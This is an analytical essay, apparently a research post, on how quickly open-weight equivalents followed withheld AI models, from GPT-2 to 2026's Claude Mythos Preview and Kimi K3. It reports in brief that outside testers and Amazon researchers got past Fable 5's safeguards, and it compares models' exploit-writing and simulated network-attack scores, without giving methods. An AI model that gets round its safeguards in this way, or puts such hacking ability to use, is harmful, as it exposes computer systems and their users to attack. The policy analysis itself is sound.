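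In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. It estimates that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already close to full marks.

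That estimate mostly concerns exploits, or working attacks on known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million of free usage, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

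By withholding the model, Anthropic probably did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, since they could use older models for that. It did more to deny them a tool for turning flaws into attacks.

### Fable 5 and the government's order

On 9 June, nine weeks after the limited release, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, but different safeguards. Separate AI systems monitor each conversation with Fable 5, and when they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

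The same safeguards divert requests that look like attempts at distillation. Anthropic worried that a rival could use Fable 5's answers to train a model nearly as strong and release it without protections.

Anthropic judged that its safeguards had become good enough for a general release. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one, although AISI made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards could not be made perfect and would sometimes block harmless requests.

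Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known time that the United States had used its export control powers in this way.

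The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the weakness narrow and argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

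The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find. All eight models Anthropic tried on the one exploit in the Amazon report could reproduce it.

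Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, though, the order denied Anthropic's customers an ability that another company was giving away. On 12 June, the day of the order, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.7-Code, a version for programmers, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.7-Code* (2026).

### The request to OpenAI

The administration took a softer approach to OpenAI. Late in June, two White House offices asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

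OpenAI agreed, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems. After government experts tested the model further, OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

It is unclear how voluntary any of this was. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June set up a scheme for companies to offer the government early access to a new model for up to 30 days. The order rules out compulsory licences. When a source described the July decision as a green light, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, which probably made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse.

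The government imposed these limits, not a developer worried about its own model, but they still gave customers abroad a reason to want weights. A business in Germany that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for 19 days because of a decision in Washington that Anthropic opposed. Weights on the business's own machines would have kept working, which had been part of Zuckerberg's case for Llama.

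### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese companies published the open models that came closest to Mythos that summer. As of June, z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for the largest DeepSeek model at the time.

Moonshot AI wrote in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, in overall performance, but consistently beat the other models it had tested. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Gordon went further and called K3 a "Mythos-level model".

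This was too generous. Moonshot's claim that K3 performed competitively with Fable 5 came from one test, in which models had up to 24 hours to speed up programs that run on AI chips. A third party had run Fable 5, and because of the safeguards, Opus 4.8 may have written some of Fable 5's answers. The test also did not measure hacking ability, the reason Anthropic had withheld Mythos.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot's licence lets anyone use the model internally or build it into a product, with further conditions for some other uses.

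Along with K3's weights, Moonshot also published a technical report and three pieces of K3's training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). One moves data quickly between chips when a model is split across many of them, another speeds up a step in K3's design, and the third runs many practice environments for training agents. Few people can run K3, which needs dozens of linked chips, but a laboratory building its own model can use the software at a much smaller scale.

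The OpenMythos project is a guess at the network design, or architecture, of Mythos, although its name suggests an open copy. Anthropic has not published the design, so nobody outside the company can check the guess. Even a correct guess would not reproduce Mythos's abilities, which also depend on training that requires data and an enormous amount of compute. OpenMythos therefore doesn't count in measuring how quickly the public got an equivalent.

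### The joint British and American test of K3

K3 was available only on Moonshot's servers for its first 11 days. During that time, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's hacking ability. They published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated them on 12 August.

The main test of exploits was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models get credit for each stage they reach toward a complete attack. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

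The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the target. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average, or about 49%. A model with a 7% success rate would have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 41, so K3's real success rate on flaws like these is probably below 7%.

The testers also ran K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview. AISI gave every model the same limit of 100 million tokens, so we can compare K3 with the April models.

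| Model | Who could use it | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, with open weights | 11 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's customers | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, with open weights | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Glasswing partners | 22 | 3 |
| Most capable American models, July | Varied | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

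On this test K3 was about as good as Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic had before Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 16 steps from 17, but the difference between 17 and 28.5 is unlikely to be luck. CAISI and AISI warned that the results were preliminary. Because K3 was still on Moonshot's servers, they could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

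The comparison also leaves out safeguards. The testers switched them off on the American models to measure the models' maximum capability, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of the testing. A criminal would therefore be choosing between K3 at full strength and Fable 5 with its useful answers blocked, and K3 may well be the better tool even though it is clearly the weaker model.

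Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests either, so Anthropic's customers could already rent roughly the same ability. The difference is that Anthropic could monitor them and close their accounts.

### How much time Anthropic gained

How long the public waited depends on what we count as an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

| What the public got | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
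| Mythos-class general ability as a paid service, with hacking requests blocked (Fable 5) | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Open weights close to the leading closed models in general ability (Kimi K3) | 27 July | 16 weeks |
| Open weights with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview | After July | More than 16 weeks |

The last row matters most, because Anthropic withheld the model over its hacking ability. In late July, 16 weeks after the announcement, the best open model was still at about the level Anthropic had reached before Mythos Preview. The wait for an equivalent was longer than 16 weeks, but we can't tell from the July results how much longer. The best open result on The Last Ones had risen from 11 steps to 17 in about a month, so the remaining wait might have been short.

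Sixteen weeks also slightly understates the gap, because some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April and Anthropic could have released it earlier. GPT-2's copies took just over six months to appear, GPT-3's about two years and o1's 130 days, so a gap of four months or more looks unremarkable. But Anthropic held back something harder to copy than a general chatbot, and its public release of the rest in June removed much of the reason to hurry.

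Rival companies caught up sooner than the public did. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about four months behind Mythos Preview on its trend line, yet OpenAI had released it by early June. Less than 12 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Axios's source was already calling GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like". Both dates came well before the 6 to 18 months Anthropic reportedly expected it to take. OpenAI could add safeguards and restrict access, as Anthropic had, so the second strong model did not make the capability available to everyone. If the second company had been Moonshot, which releases its models' weights, it could not have enforced such limits once the weights were public.

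How defenders used the time matters as much as how long they had. Project Glasswing gave at least some of them a model to work with, which OpenAI had hardly done during the delay it gained with GPT-3. The partners make or maintain software that many people depend on, so when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it. The surge of recorded flaws at the 21 organisations in April and May suggests that they used the head start, whether the surge came from Mythos Preview or from the money.

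A small hospital benefits from those repairs only if it installs them, and it could not use Mythos Preview to check its own systems. Anthropic chose the partners, and most were large. On 6 October, six months after the limited release, Anthropic opened a wider programme in which qualified security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, including access to the Mythos models. Withholding the model therefore delayed defenders outside the first group by six months, or by two if Fable 5's restricted version was good enough for their work.

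### Whether anyone built K3 because of Mythos

Moonshot's announcement of the weights, in Chinese, does not mention Mythos or Anthropic, though it would have been a good place to say so if withholding Mythos had provoked the company. Moonshot says there that it hoped to speed up the deployment and spread of frontier AI and to support research towards artificial general intelligence. The Chinese news site ifeng reports similar aims, such as building up the open-weight community and making models easier to deploy and develop.

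A company that resented Anthropic might not say so in a press release, so the dates are better evidence. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025, nine months before Mythos Preview, and kept publishing its models after that. K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The first stage of training a leading model can take months, and the design comes before that, so Moonshot had probably started on K3 before it knew Mythos existed. Its president said earlier in the year that it could not afford to simply use more computing power and had concentrated on efficiency instead.

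Moonshot also had ordinary business reasons to publish a high-profile model that summer. It had raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of more than $20 billion, and was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. It charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, less than a third of Fable 5's $50 and more than three times GLM-5.2's price. Publishing the weights drew attention from customers who might then pay for the hosted version.

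The publicity around GPT-3 influenced Google and DeepMind indirectly, by showing which abilities were worth pursuing. Mythos's publicity does not seem to have influenced Moonshot this way, since K3 was strongest in general programming and weak at the exploits that had made Mythos famous.

Anthropic's restrictions may also have slowed copying. A rival could not train on Mythos Preview's answers without an account at one of the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days before the government's order and for about two weeks between the order and Moonshot's announcement of K3, so distillation had little time to make much difference.

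### The open letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

K3 prompted an argument in the United States about whether the government should restrict open weights. On Friday 24 July, three days before the weights came out, 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. By Monday Anthropic was the only large American AI laboratory that had not signed.

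Most of the signatories had something to gain. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta released one of its own the following month. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, so they gave up very little by supporting open weights in general. Their signatures are weak evidence that they think a model with Mythos's hacking ability should be public.

Anthropic's critics noticed its absence at once. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote on X that "the entire tech industry (save for Anthropic)" had come out in favour of open-source AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accused Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government banned Fable 5 in June, Anthropic protested that officials should not pull a useful model off the market over a small risk, but six weeks later it declined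 to make the same argument for anyone else.

The two cases are less alike than this suggests, because Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 rested on being able to keep working on the model after release. It could watch for misuse, store business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and block a newly discovered weakness, as it did in under three weeks. A developer can do none of this once the weights are public. Someone can consistently think that the government was wrong about Fable 5 and that a model of the same strength should not have open weights.

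Constantin's criticism is stronger on the question of evidence. In June Anthropic argued that officials should judge a model's risk by what it adds to models already available. OpenAI had used that test for gpt-oss, and other open-weight developers could too. In AISI's simulated attack, K3 did only slightly better than Opus 4.6, which anyone with a credit card could already use. By Anthropic's own standard, K3's weights would add risk mainly because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

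Anthropic has also asked for strict rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models, which would be hard on open ones. If a company must be able to fix a serious weakness soon after learning of it, it cannot publish weights. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones, so such a rule would help its business. This doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it explains why companies that depend on open models distrust it.

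That summer, politicians in Washington looked for ways to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. Gordon reports that officials also discussed making Chinese models less attractive, perhaps by encouraging American alternatives. Officials debated banning Chinese open-weight models but decided against it.

A ban would have mainly affected people who obey American law. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had built its own coding agent with the help of a Kimi model, and the delivery company DoorDash was using another for simpler work. Both would have had to stop. Criminals and businesses in other countries could have kept using K3, because its weights were on servers around the world within hours of the release. The government had cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in one evening by writing to one company in San Francisco, but no single company could have withdrawn K3.

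## Withheld models that were not openly copied

Between 2020 and 2022, Google, its sister company DeepMind and Microsoft withheld at least six language models that were among the best of their day, and no public project trained a full-size copy of any of them under its own name. People still talk about GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1 partly because somebody copied them, so anyone who studies only famous cases like these will conclude that copying normally follows withholding.

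| Model | Announced | Parameters | Reason for withholding it | Open response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Safety and bias | A similar model from Facebook after three months |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | None given | None |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | 137 billion | Safety and fairness | Code only |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | Possible harm | None |
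| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | None beyond Gopher's | None by name, but LLaMA came close after 11 months |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | Ethical concerns, according to a former engineer | Code only |

Cottier counted nine models of GPT-3's class before Meta's OPT-175B. Four of them are on this list, which could be longer because nobody seems to have tried to rebuild the other five either. "None" means that no project to rebuild the model became widely known, since abandoned projects leave little trace.

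### Google's chatbots

Meena was a chatbot that could talk about any subject. Judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, so a bot that always answered "I don't know" could not score well. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best existing chatbots.

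Google published Meena's design and a set of its conversations but kept the weights and offered no public demonstration. In the blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) attributed this to the difficulty of dealing with safety and bias. They added that Google might release the weights in the coming months, but it never did. Meena's team had wanted at least a limited release like GPT-2's, but Google's leaders refused, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Executives also worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising.

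Meena is the weakest example of an uncopied model. In April 2020 Facebook released the weights and code of its own chatbot, BlenderBot, in three sizes, one of which had 2.7 billion parameters and a design that roughly followed Meena's. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) reported in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that people comparing conversations found the best BlenderBot more engaging than Meena 75% of the time. The Meena conversations were ones Google had published, because Facebook had no access to the model.

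*A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a survey of the field, complains that no research group could reproduce Meena's results. Although the exact model could not be reproduced, most people who wanted a similar chatbot could use Facebook's. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) used Facebook's because Meena was not available to test. Meena's closure probably had little to do with Facebook's decision to publish, because Facebook's team had been publishing chatbot software since 2017 and argued for openness without complaining about Google.

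Google's researchers turned Meena into LaMDA, a much larger chatbot. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it on stage in May 2021, where it played the planet Pluto. The technical paper, *LaMDA* (2022), reports that training on replies people had labeled as good or bad greatly improved the model, although these labels amounted to less than 0.001% of its original training text. In a test where LaMDA played Mount Everest, judges found 65% of its replies helpful, compared with 18% for the model without this training. About 30% of the Everest replies still contained facts that the judges could not trace to a known source, which gives some support to Google's view that LaMDA wasn't ready for the public.

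Programmers have posted code for the designs of LaMDA and PaLM, Google's largest model of 2022. Such code lets people train a small version, but few could afford the data and computing for a full-size one. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told Cottier that the company withheld models like these mainly because of ethical concerns, and that her managers were sincerely worried. EleutherAI came closest to an open copy of PaLM when it rebuilt Minerva, a mathematics model that Google had made by training PaLM further, but it did not rebuild PaLM itself.

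### Turing-NLG and Gopher

Microsoft called Turing-NLG the largest language model ever published, but it released only a blog post and gave a few academics a private demonstration. The post, *Turing-NLG*, gives no reason for withholding the weights. When a journalist asked about its intentions, Microsoft replied that it planned no further paper and had no details to share, as The Register's *Meet Clippy 9000* (2020) reports. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper came out less than four months later, and after that a copy of Turing-NLG, a tenth of GPT-3's size, would have impressed few people.

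Microsoft withheld Turing-NLG's weights, but VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model* reports that it released DeepSpeed, its software for training large models, on the day it announced Turing-NLG. According to Microsoft, DeepSpeed let it train Turing-NLG on 256 GPUs in a configuration that would otherwise have needed 1,024. EleutherAI used DeepSpeed to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which is slightly larger than Turing-NLG, and released the model one day short of two years after Microsoft's announcement.

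DeepMind was firmer about withholding Gopher. The model's documentation in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) lists DeepMind's own researchers as its users and rules out making it public. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that the aim was to limit the spread of things that could cause harm unless they were further aligned with human intentions. DeepMind also withheld the training text and the software used to clean it.

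But DeepMind described the cleaning rules precisely enough for others to write the software themselves. It threw out any web page with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, and any page whose average word was shorter than three characters or longer than ten. It required at least two words from a short list of common ones, such as "the" and "with", and limited how much of a page could be repeated text. Ai2 later used versions of these rules to clean the text for OLMo. DeepMind also wrote in its documentation that collecting a fresh version of the dataset would be relatively cheap.

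### Chinchilla's rule

DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but outperformed it. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% to Gopher's 60%. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla, but its paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), explained how to get the same improvement.

The question was how to spend a fixed amount of compute. A developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that size and text should grow together. If *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens of training text and *C* the number of arithmetic operations, then approximately:

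- *C* = 6 × *N* × *D*, the usual estimate of the compute for a training run.
- *D* = 20 × *N*, the balance that DeepMind's results favour.
- Putting the second into the first gives *C* = 120 × *N*², so *N* is the square root of *C*/120.

OpenAI used about 3.15 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 51 billion parameters (the square root of 3.15 × 10²³ / 120) on about 1 trillion tokens. That model could have been better than GPT-3, and at less than a third of the size it would have been much cheaper to run. Under the same rule, a developer with four times the compute should double both the parameters and the tokens.

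DeepMind's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter came too late for BLOOM, which BigScience had begun training 18 days earlier with only about two tokens per parameter. Meta used the rule for the largest LLaMA model, whose ratio is almost the same as Chinchilla's, but deliberately trained the smallest on about 150 tokens per parameter. The rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but Meta also wanted a model that took little compute to run, so it made sense to train a small model for longer. In March 2023 the chip maker Cerebras published seven open-weight models that followed the rule closely.

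In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI also checked the rule itself, using data they partly reconstructed from a graph in DeepMind's paper. They found that one of the paper's three methods of estimating the best balance had given faulty results, and that a corrected version agreed with the other two.

LLaMA's largest model beat Chinchilla on several tests but trailed it on MMLU, where it scored 63.4%. When LLaMA leaked, about 11 months after DeepMind's paper, the public gained a rough equivalent of Chinchilla. Nobody had called it a copy, so a list of announced replications would miss it. DeepMind withheld Chinchilla's weights, but its paper improved the open models whose developers followed its training advice.

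### GPT-4, where OpenAI withheld the method too

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 through ChatGPT and an API. Its technical report gave test scores but left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. OpenAI said it would share more details with some outside parties who could advise it on whether to be more open.

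Several groups objected or tried to catch up. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the German non-profit LAION started a petition for a publicly funded supercomputer on which researchers could build open models of GPT-4's class. In April a Saudi university group, noting that GPT-4's technical details remained undisclosed, released MiniGPT-4. It connected an open image-recognition model to an open chatbot to imitate GPT-4's ability to discuss pictures, which OpenAI had demonstrated but not yet released to the public. MiniGPT-4 was far less capable than GPT-4 overall. In December Arthur Mensch, the head of the French start-up Mistral, promised an open model at GPT-4's level in 2024.

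Meta got there first, by a day. These are the scores the developers reported.

| Test | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, school and university subjects | 86.4% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 92.0% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 67.0% | 81.7% | 89.0% |

An open-weight model beat the original GPT-4 on two of these tests after 13 months and on all three after 16. The test questions had been online for years, so newer models may have had an unfair advantage from seeing some of them in training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If it could have published the model then, withholding it delayed open access to a model that scored this well by about 23 months. By July 2024, OpenAI was selling the newer GPT-4o.

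OpenAI's secrecy about how it built GPT-4 doesn't seem to have hindered Meta much. In July 2023 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said was GPT-4's design, a "mixture of experts" in which only part of the network works on each token. OpenAI did not confirm this. Meta chose a simpler design for Llama 3.1, in which the whole network works on every token. The largest version matched GPT-4 without reproducing it, and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 120 times as many as GPT-3. A volunteer group could not have matched GPT-4 even with OpenAI's full recipe, because it could not have paid for the compute.

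### What the uncopied models had in common

The clearest difference between these models and the ones that were copied is public use. People could buy access to GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, so they knew what the models could do and what they disliked about the terms. Nobody outside DeepMind could build a product on Gopher, so outsiders had little to miss. Minerva is an exception, because EleutherAI copied it without having used it. But mathematicians knew exactly what they would do with a model like Minerva, and few people had such a definite use for Gopher.

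Publicity alone was not enough to prompt an open copy. LaMDA was in newspapers around the world in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that it was sentient, but nobody built an open version. Five months later OpenAI made ChatGPT available to the public, and open imitations appeared within months.

Cost explains why some withheld models were not openly copied, but not others. PaLM took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3, which put it beyond any volunteer group. A rich company could have afforded to copy Turing-NLG or Meena in 2020. Sponsorship may also have mattered, since Google gave free computing to people copying OpenAI's models but had an obvious reason not to fund copies of its own.

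Also, few people were able to build large open models, and they could not copy every withheld one. By the time Google announced PaLM, Meta had already trained OPT-175B and BigScience was training BLOOM. Both had targeted GPT-3 because it was the best-known model. Someone who wanted to study a large language model did not need separate copies of GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. So some of the models that were not copied still had an open substitute, though a weaker one, built in response to OpenAI.

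### Saying nothing, and saying no

A developer can withhold a model by keeping it secret or by announcing it without releasing it. Google worked on Meena for years before making it public, so outsiders could not resent or imitate it during that time. DeepMind finished training Gopher a year before describing it. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG without warning about its dangers, and the model drew some mockery from The Register but no rival project. OpenAI had focused on danger when it announced GPT-2, and students were rebuilding the model within months. GPT-2 was also much cheaper to copy than Turing-NLG, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

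A developer that keeps a model secret also withholds the news that such a model is worth building. Rethink Priorities thinks this knowledge was the only thing Google and DeepMind lacked before GPT-3. The companies best able to act on such news do not need the weights.

Google and DeepMind withheld LaMDA and Chinchilla, but some researchers who knew how to build the models left and helped found new companies. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of LaMDA's leading researchers, left Google in late 2021, frustrated that it would not release their chatbot. They founded Character Technologies, which opened a chatbot service to the public the next year. Mensch, one of Chinchilla's researchers, left DeepMind and helped found Mistral, which publishes its models' weights.

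## How fast copies came, and whether withholding caused them

Outsiders rebuilt some withheld models within months and did not rebuild others. The waits below run from the day a developer announced a model to the day anyone could download one roughly as good, so they exclude any time the developer kept the finished model private before announcing it.

| Withheld model, and the reason given | Who responded, and their stated motive | Who paid | Months to an open counterpart | How close it came | Lasting capacity |
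|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019: misuse | Brown students: research access, and to show that copying was easy | Google | 6 | Slightly worse than the full GPT-2 | The OpenWebText dataset; Leahy's separate copy gave EleutherAI a founder and spare chips |
| GPT-3, May 2020: revenue, running costs, misuse | EleutherAI, Meta, BigScience: access for researchers | Google and CoreWeave; Meta; the French state | 25 (23 for researchers Meta approved) | About equal, though BLOOM lagged in English | The Pile, the OPT logbook, training software |
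| LLaMA, February 2023: misuse | A leaker; then RedPajama and OpenLLaMA: commercial use | Google, Stability AI and a US government supercomputer | A week by leak, 4 by copying | Identical by leak; about equal in small sizes | RedPajama's dataset, llama.cpp |
| GPT-4, March 2023: competition, safety | Meta: independence from rivals' platforms, cheap and adaptable models | Meta | 16 | Better on three common tests | Llama weights that DeepSeek and others adapted |
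| o1, September 2024: monitoring, competition | DeepSeek: hiring and a culture of sharing | The hedge fund High-Flyer | 4 | Equal in mathematics, worse on facts | A published training method, small reasoning models |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: hacking ability | Moonshot: spreading frontier AI, with no mention of Mythos | Moonshot and its investors | 3½ in general ability, longer in hacking | Well short in hacking | Software for training very large models |
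| LaMDA, Gopher and PaLM, 2021–2022: possible harm | Nobody at full size | | No direct copy | | |

How long the public waited for an equivalent of a withheld model does not track the developer's stated reasons for withholding it or the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3, yet the wait for an equivalent was nine months shorter. By 2024 Meta had enough chips and had decided to publish, while no company with enough chips had made that decision in 2020.

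Open models may not yet have matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports in October 2026 that the best open model for hacking, z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was available by August, so if Epoch AI counted back from the model's release, it matched closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Even so, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped.

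### The average gap between open and closed models

Several groups have measured how far open models trail in general. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap for that day is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average over all the days. Epoch AI's estimates have changed as follows:

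- In 2024 it gave a range of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, which Özcan and colleagues quote.
- For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index.
- For January to May 2026 it found four months, or 8 points.
- In October 2026 it found six to seven months for hacking ability alone.

The "not significantly better" test is generous to the open model. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the scores, and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the 2026 gap grows from four months to six.

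Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI can finish half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, and open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long, so when a closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about 7 hours. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but I would not rely on that forecast because Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction.

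*How far behind are open models* measures the gap on 17 tests as the time from when the first closed model passes a given score, such as 60%, to when the first open model does. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public questions. Testers may also have run the open models through hosting companies that degraded them slightly.

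Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to beat the first closed model of each new kind. By their combined score, DeepSeek first passed o1-preview with its May 2025 update to R1, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. Open models took 4.8 to 6 months to beat the first closed models that worked well as agents. The authors conclude that the catch-up time halves each time, but it fell by less than half here, since 4.8 and 6 months are 56% and 71% of 8.5 months.

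On hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open models from 2026 trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. It warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Why an average gap cannot show provocation

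A steady four-month gap could mean that open developers copy each closed model as soon as it appears, or that they ignore closed models and benefit from the same improvements in chips and methods four months later. To tell these apart, we would need to compare periods when the leading developer published its best model with periods when it did not. We cannot make that comparison because the best models were closed throughout the years these estimates cover.

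The gap also changes for reasons unrelated to copying. If Moonshot kept its next model private, the measured gap might widen by months, though Moonshot would be as capable as before. A closed developer that tests longer before release makes its rivals look faster. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

### Whether withheld models attract more copying

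Outsiders tried to rebuild at least five withheld models: GPT-2, GPT-3, Minerva, LLaMA and o1. For at least four others, Turing-NLG, LaMDA, Gopher and PaLM, they produced nothing beyond code. Even for GPT-3, Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate it, by Meta and EleutherAI, and only Meta's succeeded.

LLaMA gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. RedPajama and OpenLLaMA rebuilt it while Meta barred commercial use, but neither group rebuilt Llama 2, which most companies could use. The restriction probably motivated the rebuilds.

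People who can download a model usually adapt it instead of rebuilding it, so counting copies understates interest in published models. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) combined publication records with GitHub data and found that language model researchers became significantly more active after LLaMA came out. DeepSeek's publication of R1 also led to more language model research, including Open-R1.

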